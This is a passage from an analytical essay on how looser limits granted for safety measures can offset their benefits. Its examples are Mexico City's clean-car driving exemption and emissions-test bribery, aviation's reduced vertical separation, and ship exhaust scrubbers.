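Under Mexico City's Hoy No Circula programme (roughly "doesn't run today"), a car that passes a strict emissions test gets a windscreen sticker that lets it run every day, while other cars must stay off the road one weekday a week. The sticker serves much the same purpose as a course certificate in British Columbia. The activity is driving and the harm is air pollution. Cleaner engines and exhaust systems are the safety measure, the test is the verification, and the exemption from the weekly ban is the looser limit. *Análisis de una contingencia anunciada* (2016), a study by the Mexican think tank IMCO, estimated that particle pollution causes 1,823 premature deaths a year in the Valley of Mexico.

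### From a ban on every car to an exemption for clean ones

The programme began in 1989 by banning each car from the road for one weekday a week, based on the last digit of its number plate. In a 2008 study, the economist Lucas Davis compared pollution readings from before and after the ban and found no improvement in air quality. He found that the number of cars rose and that the fleet shifted towards used, high-emission ones, which suggests that families bought an old second car for the banned day. They could then drive it on other days too. In 2017 Davis also found no improvement from extending the ban to Saturdays.

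An exemption for clean cars gives people a reason to buy one clean car instead of two dirty ones. According to Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, the city has since 1997 exempted cars that are new enough and meet a stricter emissions limit than the ordinary one. At first a car had to be a 1993 model or later. From 2004 it had to be no more than ten years old, and by 2015 no more than eight. Stickers marked 0 and 00 carried the exemption, and stickers 1 and 2 did not.

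The age limit was crude, because it kept a well-maintained twelve-year-old car off the road even if its exhaust was as clean as a new car's. But an owner can't easily fake a car's age, whereas they can bribe someone for a passing test result. *Behind the mist of corruption* (2020), a Chilean thesis, compares the two kinds of rule and treats the central trade-off as one between a test's greater precision and its vulnerability to corruption.

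### What the Supreme Court decided in 2015

The court held that judges could suspend the age limit for a car owner while they decided that owner's lawsuit against it, according to Portal Automotriz's *Avala Corte que autos del 2007 y anteriores puedan obtener el holograma*. Owners had sued on the grounds that the limit treated people in identical situations differently. The court did not rule on whether the limit was lawful, although news reports usually describe it as having struck the limit down. It also did not promise anyone a sticker. The court thought the public interest was safe because each car would still have to pass the technical test.

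*A Multiscale Analysis of the Tropospheric and Stratospheric Mechanisms* (Barrett, Raga and colleagues, 2019) reports that in July 2015 the city's environmental authorities removed the restriction on cars older than eight years, provided they met the emissions limits. This extended the exemption to older cars whose owners had never gone to court.

The number of cars that benefited is uncertain. The federal environment secretary said the decision had put an extra 1.4 million cars a day on the streets, according to El Universal (2016), but that figure is too high if the old rule kept each car off the road one weekday a week. When officials later applied such a ban to every car, they expected it to remove about a million cars a day, according to La Jornada's *Vehículos no circularán un día a la semana* (2016). Exempting only some cars from the same ban cannot have added more than a million.

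The 1.4 million is more likely the number of cars that gained the exemption. Spread over five weekdays, they would add about 280,000 cars a day, or 5 to 6 per cent of those already allowed out. The increase in cars actually driven would be at most that large, since some owners would leave their cars at home anyway.

Barrett and colleagues give a much higher figure, a 20 per cent rise in traffic within six months. *The severe ozone smog episode in Mexico-City in March 2016* (Rappenglück, Osibanjo and colleagues, 2018) also gives 20 per cent, but for the "traffic fleet", which could mean the cars allowed to run rather than the driving done. Both take the number from a 2017 paper by Velasco and Retama, and Retama, who worked in the city's air-monitoring office, co-wrote all three. The three therefore amount to one estimate. Neither later work explains how the rise was measured or how much traffic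 would have grown without the change. An exemption that gave about a quarter of the fleet one extra weekday on the road could hardly have raised traffic by 20 per cent by itself.

### The ozone emergency of March 2016

Eight months after the change, Mexico City had its first ozone emergency in more than a decade. Ozone forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and organic vapours, many of which come from vehicle exhaust. On 14 March one station recorded 210 parts per billion, compared with a legal limit of 95 averaged over an hour. Some stations stayed above the limit until 17 March.

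In July, the Comisión Ambiental de la Megalópolis, which coordinates air policy across the region, and the national ecology institute met Mexico's human rights commission. According to the commission's account of the meeting (CNDH, 2016), the two bodies said the bad air since March was mainly due to cars becoming exempt by moving from stickers 1 and 2 to sticker 0.

But Barrett and colleagues traced the episode to a storm system that crossed central Mexico on about 10 March and was among the most intense at that latitude in records going back to 1948. It drew ozone-rich air down from the stratosphere. *Stratosphere–Troposphere Exchange and Surface Ozone Pollution over Tropical Regions*, a preprint by Lopez-Bravo, Caetano and Franco-Díaz (2025), estimates a contribution near the ground that works out at about 48 parts per billion, roughly half the legal limit. Most of this air had moved on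 by 13 March, but the storm left behind weak winds, strong sunshine and a layer of warm air that trapped the city's own pollution.

The trapping alone could have had a larger effect than any plausible number of extra cars. Osibanjo, Rappenglück and Retama (2021), in *Anatomy of the March 2016 severe ozone smog episode in Mexico-City*, found that the layer of air in which pollution mixes by day shrank from about 2.5 kilometres deep to between 1.2 and 1.7. That would raise the concentration of the same amount of exhaust by about 50 to 110 per cent. Ozone doesn't rise in proportion to exhaust, so this is only a rough guide, but the daily ozone measurements support the same conclusion. On 10 March, no station in the city measured more than 69 parts per billion. Four days later, with essentially the same cars on the road, the peak was three times as high.

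Weather therefore explains why the emergency came that week, but the extra cars could still have made it worse, since stagnant air does more damage in a city that is already producing more exhaust. How much worse is hard to say, partly because ozone formation in central Mexico City depends more on organic vapours than on nitrogen oxides, and traffic emits 85 per cent of the nitrogen oxides but only 17 per cent of the vapours. Fresh exhaust also destroys ozone at night. Taking cars off the road can therefore leave ozone unchanged or even raise it, and the same chemistry could have weakened the effect of adding them. The rebound formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to activity. This is a poor assumption for ozone, but a better one for pollutants that come straight from the exhaust pipe, such as carbon monoxide.

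On 15 March, the emergency bans cut traffic by about 20 per cent, as much as the exemption had supposedly added, but ozone still reached 156 parts per billion. Barrett and colleagues think the bans may even have prolonged the episode. One day is a weak test, though, because pollution from earlier days was still in the air.

None of these studies separates the effect of the extra cars from that of the weather. The evidence supports a modest contribution of unknown size from the cars, but not the officials' claim that they were the main cause.

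### Bans for every car

On 30 March officials suspended the exemption. From 5 April to 30 June, every car had to stay off the road one weekday a week and one Saturday a month, regardless of its emissions sticker. The capital published the measure in its official gazette on 4 April, according to a later notice (Gobierno de la Ciudad de México, 2016). Gobierno del Estado de México's *Acuerdo único por el que se establecen las medidas temporales* applied similar limits in 18 neighbouring municipalities.

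Smog alerts continued under the universal ban. In May, ozone reached 1.9 times the acceptable limit, according to PROFMEX's *Ciudad de México hila 3 días con alerta por contaminación*. This time the regional commission blamed hot, dry, windless weather, but two months later it told the human rights commission that cars were mainly responsible for the bad air since March. Officials had also lowered the ozone level that triggers an emergency, so comparing the number of alerts before and after April would make the ban look less effective than it was.

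Latin American Science's commentary *How corruption is hurting Mexico City's efforts to tackle air pollution* (2016) pointed out that under the universal ban, people who had paid extra for a clean car faced the same limits as everyone else and again had a reason to buy an old second car. This is the best argument for an exemption, but it holds only if the test can tell clean cars from dirty ones.

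### Bribery at the test centres

The test was designed to be hard to cheat. Cars had to pass twice a year at licensed centres, where a computer read the exhaust directly while the car ran on rollers. The centres had cameras, and inspectors visited unannounced. The World Bank's *Emission Control* (2001) judged that the programme, after earlier evasion, "now operates well". A year later, newspaper reporters took a car with illegal emissions to seven centres chosen at random. Six passed it for a "tip" of $5 to $40.

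Cheating was possible because a technician still typed in the car's identity by hand. For a bribe, he could enter the details of a dirty car while the machine measured a clean one, often a car that another customer had just brought in. Mechanics called the clean car an *auto madrina*, or donor car.

Oliva found a way to detect the use of donor cars in the records of the 1.6 million vehicles tested in the capital in 2003. Two readings from one car are more alike than readings from two different cars. If a donor car stands in for the next customer's, two consecutive records in the same lane will show nearly the same emissions, even if one is listed as a new small car and the other as an old large one. She therefore tested at each centre whether each reading predicted the next one in the lane, after controlling for the cars' make, age, size and mileage, the testing equipment, the time of day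 and the readings in neighbouring lanes.

She found a statistically significant link at 63 of the 80 centres, using the usual 5 per cent threshold. If no centre had cheated, about four would have crossed that threshold by chance. Similar cars arriving together, such as a company's vans, could also produce matching records, so she ran further checks. The link was stronger between tests less than five minutes apart, as expected if the same car had stayed in place for both tests. At the most suspicious centres, a car's age also predicted its recorded emissions less well. A second statistical test, which shuffled the order of the records, pointed to cheating at 75 centres.

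These results show which centres cheated but not how many customers did. To estimate that, Oliva used the cleanest centres to predict how often each type of car would pass honestly, then looked for extra passes at the other centres. She concluded that at least 9.6 per cent of owners had paid a bribe of about $20. The true share could be higher, because owners of dirty cars may avoid honest centres, which would make the predicted pass rate too high. When she based the prediction on a different group of centres, the estimate rose to 14 per cent.

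The 9.6 per cent comes from Oliva's model, which covers only cars that were too old for the exemption, so it does not measure fraud in the exemption itself. The owners of these cars were paying for the basic certificate that every car needs. Owners of newer cars had a further motive, because the exemption let them drive an extra day every week. A sticker lasted about six months, so at $20 it would have cost them less than a dollar for each extra day. Owners of older cars gained the same motive when the exemption was opened to them in 2015, although the centres may have changed by then.

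Even without cheating, the test might not have made many cars cleaner. In 2003 four fifths of retests took place on the same day as the failure, which left little time for repairs, and every second retest was free. Oliva calculated that no more than about 2 per cent of retested cars had been repaired. Emissions vary between tests, so a borderline car could fail and then pass without repairs. She estimated that ending the cheating and charging more for retests would avoid 1,443 tons of pollution, worth $1.5 million in reduced mortality, but would cost car owners $3.7 million.

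### What a bought sticker does to the arithmetic

Suppose 100 cars each emit one unit of pollution per day of driving, and the ban limits them to four weekdays out of five, so that they emit 400 units a week. The city offers a fifth day to any car whose owner has it repaired to halve its emissions. If every owner makes the repair, driving rises by 25 per cent and pollution falls to 250 units. Without the extra day it would have fallen to 200, so the rebound is 25 per cent of the expected saving. The table shows what happens if some owners get the extra day by bribing a technician instead of repairing their cars.

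| Owners who bribe | Average cut in pollution per day of driving | Weekly pollution | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 per cent | 250 units | 25 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 45 per cent | 275 units | 31 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 20 per cent | 400 units | 100 per cent |
| All | 0 | 500 units | undefined |

In the last row, the city has loosened its limit and gained nothing. Pollution is 25 per cent higher than under the ban, and rebound is undefined, as it was for the driving course in British Columbia. In every row, the official records would show 100 cars tested and 100 passed.

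The example favours the exemption by assuming that honest owners repair their cars. Many of the older cars that gained the exemption in 2015 were probably clean enough already and had been disqualified only by their age. These cars pollute as much per kilometre as before, so driving them on a fifth day also adds to the total, as the extra days did for Scottish boats that already caught little cod. The addition is small if the cars are clean. But if one exempt car in ten has a sticker obtained by bribery and emits ten times as much as each of the others, those cars produce slightly more than half of the pollution from the extra day. Even a low rate of fraud can matter a lot, because owners of the dirtiest cars have the most reason to bribe.

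### A stricter test, then a looser one

In June 2016 the federal government announced rules against corruption at the test centres, according to *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016). In July, inspectors visited more than 60 centres and suspended testing lines at some of them. Several other centres voluntarily stopped work for up to three days.

The exemption returned, but by December 47 per cent fewer cars had a low-emission certificate, according to El Universal's *Tighter restrictions bar 1.5 million driving Mexico City every day* (2016), and about 700,000 vehicles had failed the test. These figures suggest that the earlier test had passed many cars that a stricter one would have failed. They don't prove that nearly half of the earlier stickers were fraudulent, because the government had changed the testing technology as well as the policing.

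The city government that took office in December 2018 stopped measuring exhaust gases and instead relied on a check of each car's diagnostic computer. Mexico News Daily's *Elimination of a vehicle emissions test triggers legal action against city* reports an estimate that this exempted 169,000 more vehicles from the restrictions. It also reports that a lawyer and a professor of environmental law sued over the change. Changing the test did not make any car cleaner, so any extra driving by those vehicles added to pollution. In 2025, cars with stickers 0 and 00 could still run every day, as could hybrid and electric cars, according to El Cronista's *Malas noticias para los conductores*.

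## Air traffic: halving the vertical distance between aircraft

Aircraft at cruising height once had to stay at least 2,000 feet above or below one another. Under a rule called reduced vertical separation, those that hold their height accurately enough may now fly 1,000 feet apart. The smaller gap relies on better altimeters and autopilots to prevent mid-air collisions. Mexico City tested cars only at test centres, but aviation authorities also check aircraft in flight. They allowed for future traffic growth before they changed the rule.

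The smaller gap affects harm per unit directly, because an aircraft with 1,000 feet of clearance has less room for error than one with 2,000. In Mexico City, by contrast, an extra day's driving did not make a car dirtier per kilometre. Airlines could have fitted the better equipment and kept the old gap, which would have made collisions even rarer. The authorities used part of that gain to allow closer spacing, which reduced safety somewhat even without any additional flights.

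### From seven cruising levels to thirteen

Altimeters calculate height from air pressure and become less accurate as the air thins. In 1960 aviation authorities therefore doubled the usual 1,000-foot vertical gap for aircraft above 29,000 feet. They chose that height mainly because of how high the aircraft of the time could fly, according to the *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flight.

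The fuel shortages of the 1970s and growing demand for airspace gave governments a reason to reconsider the vertical gap between aircraft. In 1982 Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four western European countries began studying whether it could be safely reduced. An ICAO panel reviewed the results in December 1988 and concluded that a 1,000-foot gap was technically feasible.

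The halved separation first took effect over the North Atlantic, on 27 March 1997. Europe was using it by 2004, when EUROCONTROL published *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004*. ICAO's *Specimen Air Traffic Control Operations Manual*, published the same year, offered a model for places still preparing to change. By 2012 ICAO considered the change complete worldwide.

The rule covers heights from 29,000 to 41,000 feet. That band has seven usable levels with 2,000-foot gaps and thirteen with 1,000-foot gaps.

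### Checking each aircraft

An airline needs approval from a national aviation authority for each aircraft, or for a group of nearly identical ones. Each aircraft must have two systems for measuring height, an automatic device that holds the set height, an alarm that sounds if the aircraft strays from it, and a transponder that reports the aircraft's height to controllers. The authority also reviews how the airline maintains this equipment.

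Crews cannot easily notice an altimeter error, because the autopilot uses the same faulty altimeter to hold height. They compare the aircraft's two altimeters every hour and must report a difference of more than 200 feet, but this check misses an error that affects both. Monitoring systems therefore measure the aircraft's true height independently and compare it with the true height of its assigned level. ICAO treats an aircraft as non-compliant if its total error reaches 300 feet or its altimeter error reaches 245 feet. The national authority can then suspend the aircraft's approval.

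Through these checks, the monitoring agencies for North America and the Pacific identified 278 aircraft with large altimeter errors between 2016 and 2026, according to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), from a meeting of Asia-Pacific safety monitors. Private and business aircraft made up a growing share of these.

The smaller gap applies to an aircraft only while it qualifies. Controllers must keep an unapproved aircraft out of these levels or give it more room. If severe turbulence makes it hard for aircraft to hold their height, controllers can suspend use of the 1,000-foot gap across a whole area.

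### How ICAO estimates the risk

ICAO starts with a target level of safety, the highest rate of fatal accidents per flight hour it will accept. The countries that studied the change proposed targets between 1 and 10 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. One approach was to calculate how many years would pass between collisions at a given rate, then adjust the rate until that interval seemed acceptable. The panel settled on 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours for collisions caused by errors in height-keeping equipment. A collision between two aircraft counts as two accidents.

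That target left out mistakes by pilots and controllers, turbulence and emergency descents. North Atlantic planners therefore added an overall target of 5 per billion for collisions due to a loss of vertical separation from any cause, and ICAO now cites this as the global objective.

Analysts then estimate the actual risk with a collision-risk model. For equipment errors on a single route, its core is a multiplication:

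risk per flight hour = passings per flight hour × chance of sideways overlap × chance of vertical overlap.

A passing occurs when one aircraft goes over or under another at the next level on the same route. ICAO's standard allows 2.5 passings per flight hour between aircraft flying in opposite directions. Two aircraft overlap sideways when they are so closely in line that they would collide if they were also at the same height. ICAO puts the chance of sideways overlap at 0.058, assuming that aircraft typically stray about 0.3 nautical miles from the centre of the route.

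Vertical overlap means that two aircraft assigned to levels 1,000 feet apart are at the same height. The chance of this must not exceed 1.7 in 100 million, which is too small to measure by counting cases. Analysts instead measure the height errors of many aircraft, fit a curve to them, and calculate how often two aircraft would err towards each other by a total of about 1,000 feet. Multiplying the three figures gives the target of about 2.5 accidents per billion flight hours. The full model also includes the size and speed of the aircraft, but these make little difference.

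The standard accounts for forecast traffic in the number of passings it assumes. ICAO set this at 2.5 so that aircraft built to the standard would still meet the target as traffic grew. European traffic in the original studies measured only 0.575 on the same scale, even with a cautious allowance for crossing routes, so passings could more than quadruple before exceeding ICAO's figure.

Suppose a region has one million flight hours a year, one passing per flight hour, and equipment that only just meets the standard. If traffic doubles on the same routes and levels, each aircraft will pass about twice as many others. The table shows how risk grows even though the altimeters are no less accurate.

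| Flight hours a year | Passings per flight hour | Fatal accidents per billion flight hours | Expected fatal accidents per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 million | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 2.5 million | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 3 million | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8.9 |

Doubling the traffic doubles both the risk per flight hour and the number of flight hours, so the expected number of accidents roughly quadruples. When harm grows with the square of activity, it takes much less growth to cancel a safety gain than it did at the quarry. Growth of 41 per cent, rather than 100 per cent, cancels the gain from a measure that halves the risk, and growth of 216 per cent, rather than 900 per cent, cancels the gain from one that removes nine tenths of it.

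The new levels slow this process by spreading aircraft out. If traffic were divided evenly among the levels, it would have to grow by 86 per cent before each of the thirteen was as full as the original seven had been. In practice, aircraft crowd into the levels and routes that suit them best, so the real margin is smaller.

Better navigation can also raise the risk. Aircraft that follow the centre of a route more closely are more likely to be directly above one another, and so to collide if one is at the wrong height. Halving the typical sideways error would double the chance of sideways overlap, and therefore the estimated risk. ICAO allowed for this by basing its standard on the accurate navigation it expected in future.

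ICAO requires air traffic control organisations to review every year how often aircraft pass one another. If they pass too often, the region has to manage the traffic differently or redesign its routes, though it may instead offset the excess with height-keeping that is better than the standard. ICAO advises great care with this offset, because aircraft new to the region only have to meet the standard and could use up the margin.

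### Mistakes by pilots and controllers

Equipment checks do not stop a pilot from climbing without permission or a controller from giving the next control centre the wrong height. Monitoring agencies collect reports of these errors and estimate how long each aircraft spent at the wrong level and how many levels it crossed. They use these estimates to calculate operational risk, which they add to the technical risk from equipment.

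ICAO assumes that such mistakes happen equally often whatever the gap between aircraft. That is plausible, but the same mistake can be more dangerous with a smaller gap. An aircraft that strayed by 1,000 feet would now be on the next level in use, whereas under the old rule it would have been midway between two levels. ICAO recognised the danger and told regions to ensure that operational risk did not rise, although the original feasibility target had excluded that risk.

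### Whether flying increased

ICAO's manual gives no estimate of how many extra flights the new levels brought. The old gap may have limited the choice of altitude more than the number of flights. An airline that could not get its preferred level would usually have accepted another and burned more fuel. On crowded routes, the new levels probably also made room for more flights, and cheaper flying may have attracted some passengers.

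Other factors affect traffic far more than the separation rule does. Figures in the ICAO meeting's report imply that Asia-Pacific flying fell from about 15.7 million hours in 2019 to 7.2 million in 2020, then recovered to 16.1 million by 2024, although the rule did not change during those years. Comparing traffic before and after the gap was halved would therefore reveal little about the effect of halving it. Calculating a rebound percentage would also require estimating what the collision risk would have been with the new equipment and the old gap.

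### Risk estimates for 2025

The report does show whether regions still meet the overall target of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. The table gives the estimated risk of collision from lost vertical separation in 2025, in the same unit.

| Airspace | Technical risk | Operational risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 0.09 | 7.96 | 8.05 |
| Japan | 0.35 | 2.86 | 3.21 |
| Australia, Papua New Guinea and nearby islands | 0.10 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
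| Indonesia | 0.15 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Rest of South-East Asia | 1.36 | 0.46 | 1.82 |
| South Asia and Indian Ocean | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| Mongolia | 0.76 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| South Korea | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| China | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The technical risk was well within its limit of 2.5 everywhere, which suggests that the approved equipment works. Risk in the Pacific still exceeded the overall target by about 60 per cent. Almost all of that risk came from human and coordination errors in the surrounding control system, which the equipment checks did not cover.

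Most errors on the busy routes between Hawaii and the North American mainland occurred when one control centre passed an aircraft to another. Typically, the first centre changed the aircraft's height and told the second too late or not at all. The estimated risk on these routes fell from 15.1 in 2024 to 6.4 in 2025, although the number of reported errors rose from 40 to 42. The total duration of the errors halved, and an aircraft that spends less time at an unexpected height is less likely to meet another aircraft there.

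Less traffic does not explain the improvement, because flying hours across the Pacific rose by about 1 per cent from the 1,933,809 that PARMO (2025), the Pacific monitoring agency, estimated for 2024. Controllers had started using a tool that warns of conflicts caused by incorrect handover information, although they have to start each check themselves. Honolulu's control centre plans to have a new automation system fully working in 2027. Elsewhere in the Pacific, the authorities changed the control software and gave controllers refresher training after a height deviation that lasted 64 minutes.

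Poor handovers are a problem in other regions too. In *Elevated Risk of Mid-Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025), Malaysia's aviation regulator, CAAM, warned airlines and control centres about the same kind of error. MIDRMA, the regional monitoring agency for the Middle East, estimated in its *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026) that both technical and overall risk were well below target. But its *MID RVSM Safety Monitoring Activities* (2026) described persistent problems with incomplete traffic data.

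Low figures for operational risk may also reflect missing reports. In 2025 there was one report of a height or route error for every 2,092 flight hours in South Korean airspace, and one for every 46,259 in South-East Asia. More careful controllers are unlikely to explain a 22-fold difference. The monitoring agency for much of Asia worried that some errors were going unreported, because several countries often sent in monthly returns that listed none. It received no error reports from Myanmar for 2025 and has had no data from Afghanistan since August 2021.

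Even the flying hours are uncertain, because the agencies estimate a year's total from December traffic. The meeting's report lists 5.6 million hours for South-East Asia in one place, but its reporting rates imply about 3.2 million. The estimates are more useful for locating problems than for ranking regions that all fall below the target.

### Why collision-avoidance equipment does not count

Many airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, which warns the crew about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. The American aviation regulator, FAA (2022), describes such systems as a last resort, used only after air traffic controllers and their warning equipment have failed.

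ICAO does not count the protection from collision avoidance systems when it decides how far apart aircraft must fly. In a paper for one of its air navigation conferences, ICAO stated that separation must reach its required level of safety "without considering the beneficial effect of collision avoidance". Collision avoidance must also work fully by itself when separation fails. In the North Atlantic method for assessing errors, these systems count against safety, because an aircraft that obeys a warning may leave its assigned level.

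Suppose the collision avoidance equipment would prevent four out of five of the collisions that would otherwise happen after separation failed. If planners counted that benefit, they could let the risk before collision avoidance rise to five times the target and still report that they had met it. Denser traffic would then have used up the equipment's whole benefit. The real risk would be five times the target if the equipment failed, and twice the target if it prevented only three collisions in five. Because planners do not count the benefit, the risk would stay within the target in either case.

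The two protections can also fail together. Collision-avoidance equipment relies on the heights that aircraft report, and under ICAO's procedures an aircraft reports its height from the same altimeter system used to control its altitude. An altimeter error could therefore put an aircraft at the wrong level and also give the collision-avoidance equipment the wrong height. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would underestimate the risk of both failing.

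If collision avoidance works well, this caution makes ICAO's method overstate the true risk, and airlines may have to accept wider spacing or less convenient routes than they need. That seems reasonable for a hazard that can kill everyone aboard two airliners, because it preserves a safety margin. ICAO does count some forms of rescue. The European method for assessing human error includes the chance that a controller will notice a mistake and intervene, since that is part of the separation service.

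### More flying under the same target

A target for risk per flight hour does not limit the total number of accidents. In 2025 the Asian area met the target and the combined Pacific and Japan area missed it. Asia's estimated risk per hour was about a quarter of the other area's, but aircraft flew nearly three times as many hours there, so its expected number of accidents was about four fifths of the other area's.

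If the whole Asia-Pacific region were exactly at the overall target, its 15.8 million flight hours in 2025 would imply about one collision every 25 years. If flying doubled at the same risk per hour, the region would still meet the target, but the interval would fall to about 13 years. Some of the original studies based their target on an acceptable interval between collisions. Such a target needs to become stricter as flying grows to keep that interval the same.

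A region that exceeds the target must find the cause and try to reduce the risk, but flights can continue. Hawaii's swordfish boats, by contrast, had to stop fishing when they reached a turtle cap. The estimated risk for the combined Pacific area was above the target every year from 2016 to 2019, rising each year, and again in 2025. Flights continued with the 1,000-foot gap while the authorities worked on the errors. An ICAO panel has now begun to assess extending the smaller gap above 41,000 feet. Its early work suggests that this is technically feasible, though aircraft certification and control systems would have to change first.

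Aviation authorities can manage a looser limit this way because they can learn about the risk without waiting for collisions. Asia-Pacific authorities received 1,186 reports of height and route errors in 2025, and monitoring systems routinely measure the small height errors that could add up to a collision. The governments that proposed the change studied it for six years, and the first region adopted it more than eight years after that. Without comparable records of near misses and small errors, nobody could tell whether an activity was meeting a target of five accidents per billion hours.

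## Ship fuel: exhaust scrubbers and the continued use of high-sulphur oil

In January 2020, the sulphur limit for fuel that ships burn on the open ocean fell from 3.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A ship can still use high-sulphur oil if it carries an approved scrubber, a device that washes the exhaust until it contains no more sulphur than exhaust from the cleaner fuel. The scrubber rule mainly covers sulphur, but the wash water also picks up metals and oily compounds, most of which go into the sea.

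The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, tightened the limit on sulphur in ship fuel to reduce acid pollution and fine particles in the air. The limit is 0.1 per cent in emission control areas such as the Baltic. Heavy fuel oil, the cheap residue left after a refinery distils off the lighter fuels, contains 2.6 per cent sulphur on average. A shipowner can switch to very-low-sulphur fuel oil, usually a blend, or to marine gas oil, a distilled fuel that meets even the 0.1 per cent limit. The IMO's equivalence rule also allows the owner to instead install equipment that cuts sulphur emissions at least as much as the cleaner fuel would.

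The scrubber is the safety measure, and in return ships that have one may keep burning oil that the new limit would otherwise prohibit. Activity could mean either the amount of shipping or the amount of high-sulphur oil burned, and the exemption may have increased one without increasing the other.

### How scrubbers work and what the tests cover

An open-loop scrubber sprays seawater through the exhaust once and pumps it overboard. A medium-sized ship with a 12-megawatt engine typically discharges 500 cubic metres an hour, according to *Scrubber Technology* (Hassellöv, 2022). The discharged water has a pH of about 3, compared with 8 for ordinary seawater, so it is roughly 100,000 times as acidic. The sea neutralises the acid as the two mix.

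A closed-loop scrubber reuses its water and adds an alkali, usually sodium hydroxide, to keep it working. In most cases it still discharges a few cubic metres of this water an hour, and metals build up in the water as it circulates. Hybrid systems can run in open-loop or closed-loop mode. In 2021 about 81 per cent of installed scrubbers were open-loop, 17 per cent hybrid and 1.5 per cent closed-loop.

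Inspectors check the exhaust by comparing its sulphur dioxide with its carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide indicates how much fuel the engine has burned, so the ratio shows how much sulphur escapes per tonne of fuel. A ship can either use a scrubber that officials certified in advance and log the scrubber's operating conditions, or measure the exhaust continuously.

The IMO's guidelines also limit the wash water's acidity, cloudiness, and content of nitrates and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), a group of toxic compounds found in oil and soot, but they set no limit for metals. The minimum pH is 6.5, but it applies four metres from the outlet of a stationary ship, after the water has begun to mix with the sea. Hassellöv considers the PAH limit so generous that it hardly restricts anyone. She cites a calculation that if every ship discharged the permitted maximum, shipping would release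 far more PAHs than all other sources in the world.

An open-loop scrubber removed 97 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of the bulk carrier *Hedwig Oldendorff*, according to *Marine Scrubbers vs Low-Sulfur Fuels* (Stathatou, Petrunia and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sampled the exhaust before and after the scrubber on a six-day voyage from Taicang to Hong Kong, during which the ship burned each of the three fuels in turn at four engine settings. The table gives average emissions in grams per kilowatt-hour of engine output.

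| Pollutant in the exhaust | Heavy fuel oil with scrubber | Very-low-sulphur fuel oil | Marine gas oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 0.35 | 1.85 | 0.31 |
| Fine particles | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Nitrogen oxides | about 11 | about 12 | about 11 |

The scrubber cut sulphur emissions by more than the rule requires, but the ship still emitted almost twice as many fine particles as it did with very-low-sulphur oil, and more than three times as many as with gas oil. These particle figures are only indicative, because the instrument missed the smallest particles. Sulphur and nitrogen oxides also form particles later, in the air. When Stathatou and colleagues included these particles and the emissions from producing the fuel, the scrubber performed about 10 per cent better than very-low-sulphur oil and 24 per cent worse than gas oil. Whether a scrubber makes the air cleaner therefore depends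 on which fuel the ship would otherwise have used, which in an emission control area is normally gas oil.

### The price gap that pays for the equipment

Ten ships had scrubbers in 2011 and 312 in 2016, according to Hassellöv. Most owners did not install them until the new limit was close. By August 2024 the number of ships with scrubbers had reached 5,893, according to *Bridging marine microbiota ecology and IMO policy*.

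Owners buy scrubbers because heavy fuel oil is cheaper than the low-sulphur alternatives. Between January and August 2023, very-low-sulphur oil cost $70 to $240 a tonne more than heavy fuel oil, and gas oil cost $280 to $600 more. A ship that burns 10,000 tonnes a year saves $1 million if the price gap is $100 a tonne and $4 million if it is $400. An open-loop system cost about €3.1 million on average for ships fitted around the start of 2020. Ignoring running costs, an owner would recover that in more than three years at the smaller gap and in less than one at the larger.

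Researchers who combined the tracked movements of 3,818 scrubber-fitted ships with fuel prices estimated that 51 per cent had recovered the cost of their scrubbers by the end of 2022, and that the fleet as a whole had a net gain of €4.7 billion. More than 95 per cent of open-loop systems had paid for themselves within five years, but the ships with five years of data had installed scrubbers before 2018, mainly to avoid buying gas oil in emission control areas. Scrubbers may take longer to pay for themselves on ships that would otherwise burn low-sulphur blends, which are cheaper than gas oil.

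### More shipping or more of the dirtier fuel

Cheaper fuel could increase shipping, just as a more efficient engine can increase energy use. Owners might cut freight rates and attract more cargo, or sail faster. *Life Stage-Dependent Toxicity and Interactions of Scrubber-Related Metal Mixtures in Marine Zooplankton* reports that sea trade recently grew by 2.2 per cent in a year, compared with an average of 1.8 per cent from 2013 to 2023. That difference is small and could have many causes, including recovery from the pandemic.

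An earlier rule change suggests that the effect on cargo is weak. The 0.1 per cent limit that took effect in northern Europe in 2015 did not drive cargo onto roads and railways, although the industry had feared that more expensive fuel would do so. Fuel prices happened to fall at the time, so this is an imperfect test. But if a jump in fuel costs shifts little cargo away from ships, avoiding that jump probably adds little cargo.

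Even a large increase in shipping would not have cancelled the reduction in sulphur dioxide emissions. On the figures from the *Hedwig Oldendorff*, a ship with a scrubber would have to sail about five times as far as the same ship on very-low-sulphur oil to emit as much.

The effect on fuel is much clearer. Heavy fuel oil once dominated the market and now makes up about a quarter of the fuel that ships buy. Its use is far lower than in the years before 2020. But compared with a sulphur limit that had no exemption, nearly all of the remaining use is due to scrubbers, since ships could not otherwise burn the oil legally. The same two baselines applied to the quarry that reopened after a ban.

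The exemption for ships with scrubbers brought heavy fuel oil back to the Baltic, where the 0.1 per cent sulphur limit should have kept it out from 2015. These ships had burned 9.6 million tonnes of it there by the end of 2022, mostly after 2019. The number operating in the area peaked at 957 in 2020.

### From the air into the water

A scrubber puts more of the pollution from a ship's exhaust into the sea, along the ship's track. Without one, some of it would still settle on the sea, but spread thinly over a wide area. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states not to "transform one type of pollution into another", and Hassellöv argues that the wide use of scrubbers conflicts with this duty.

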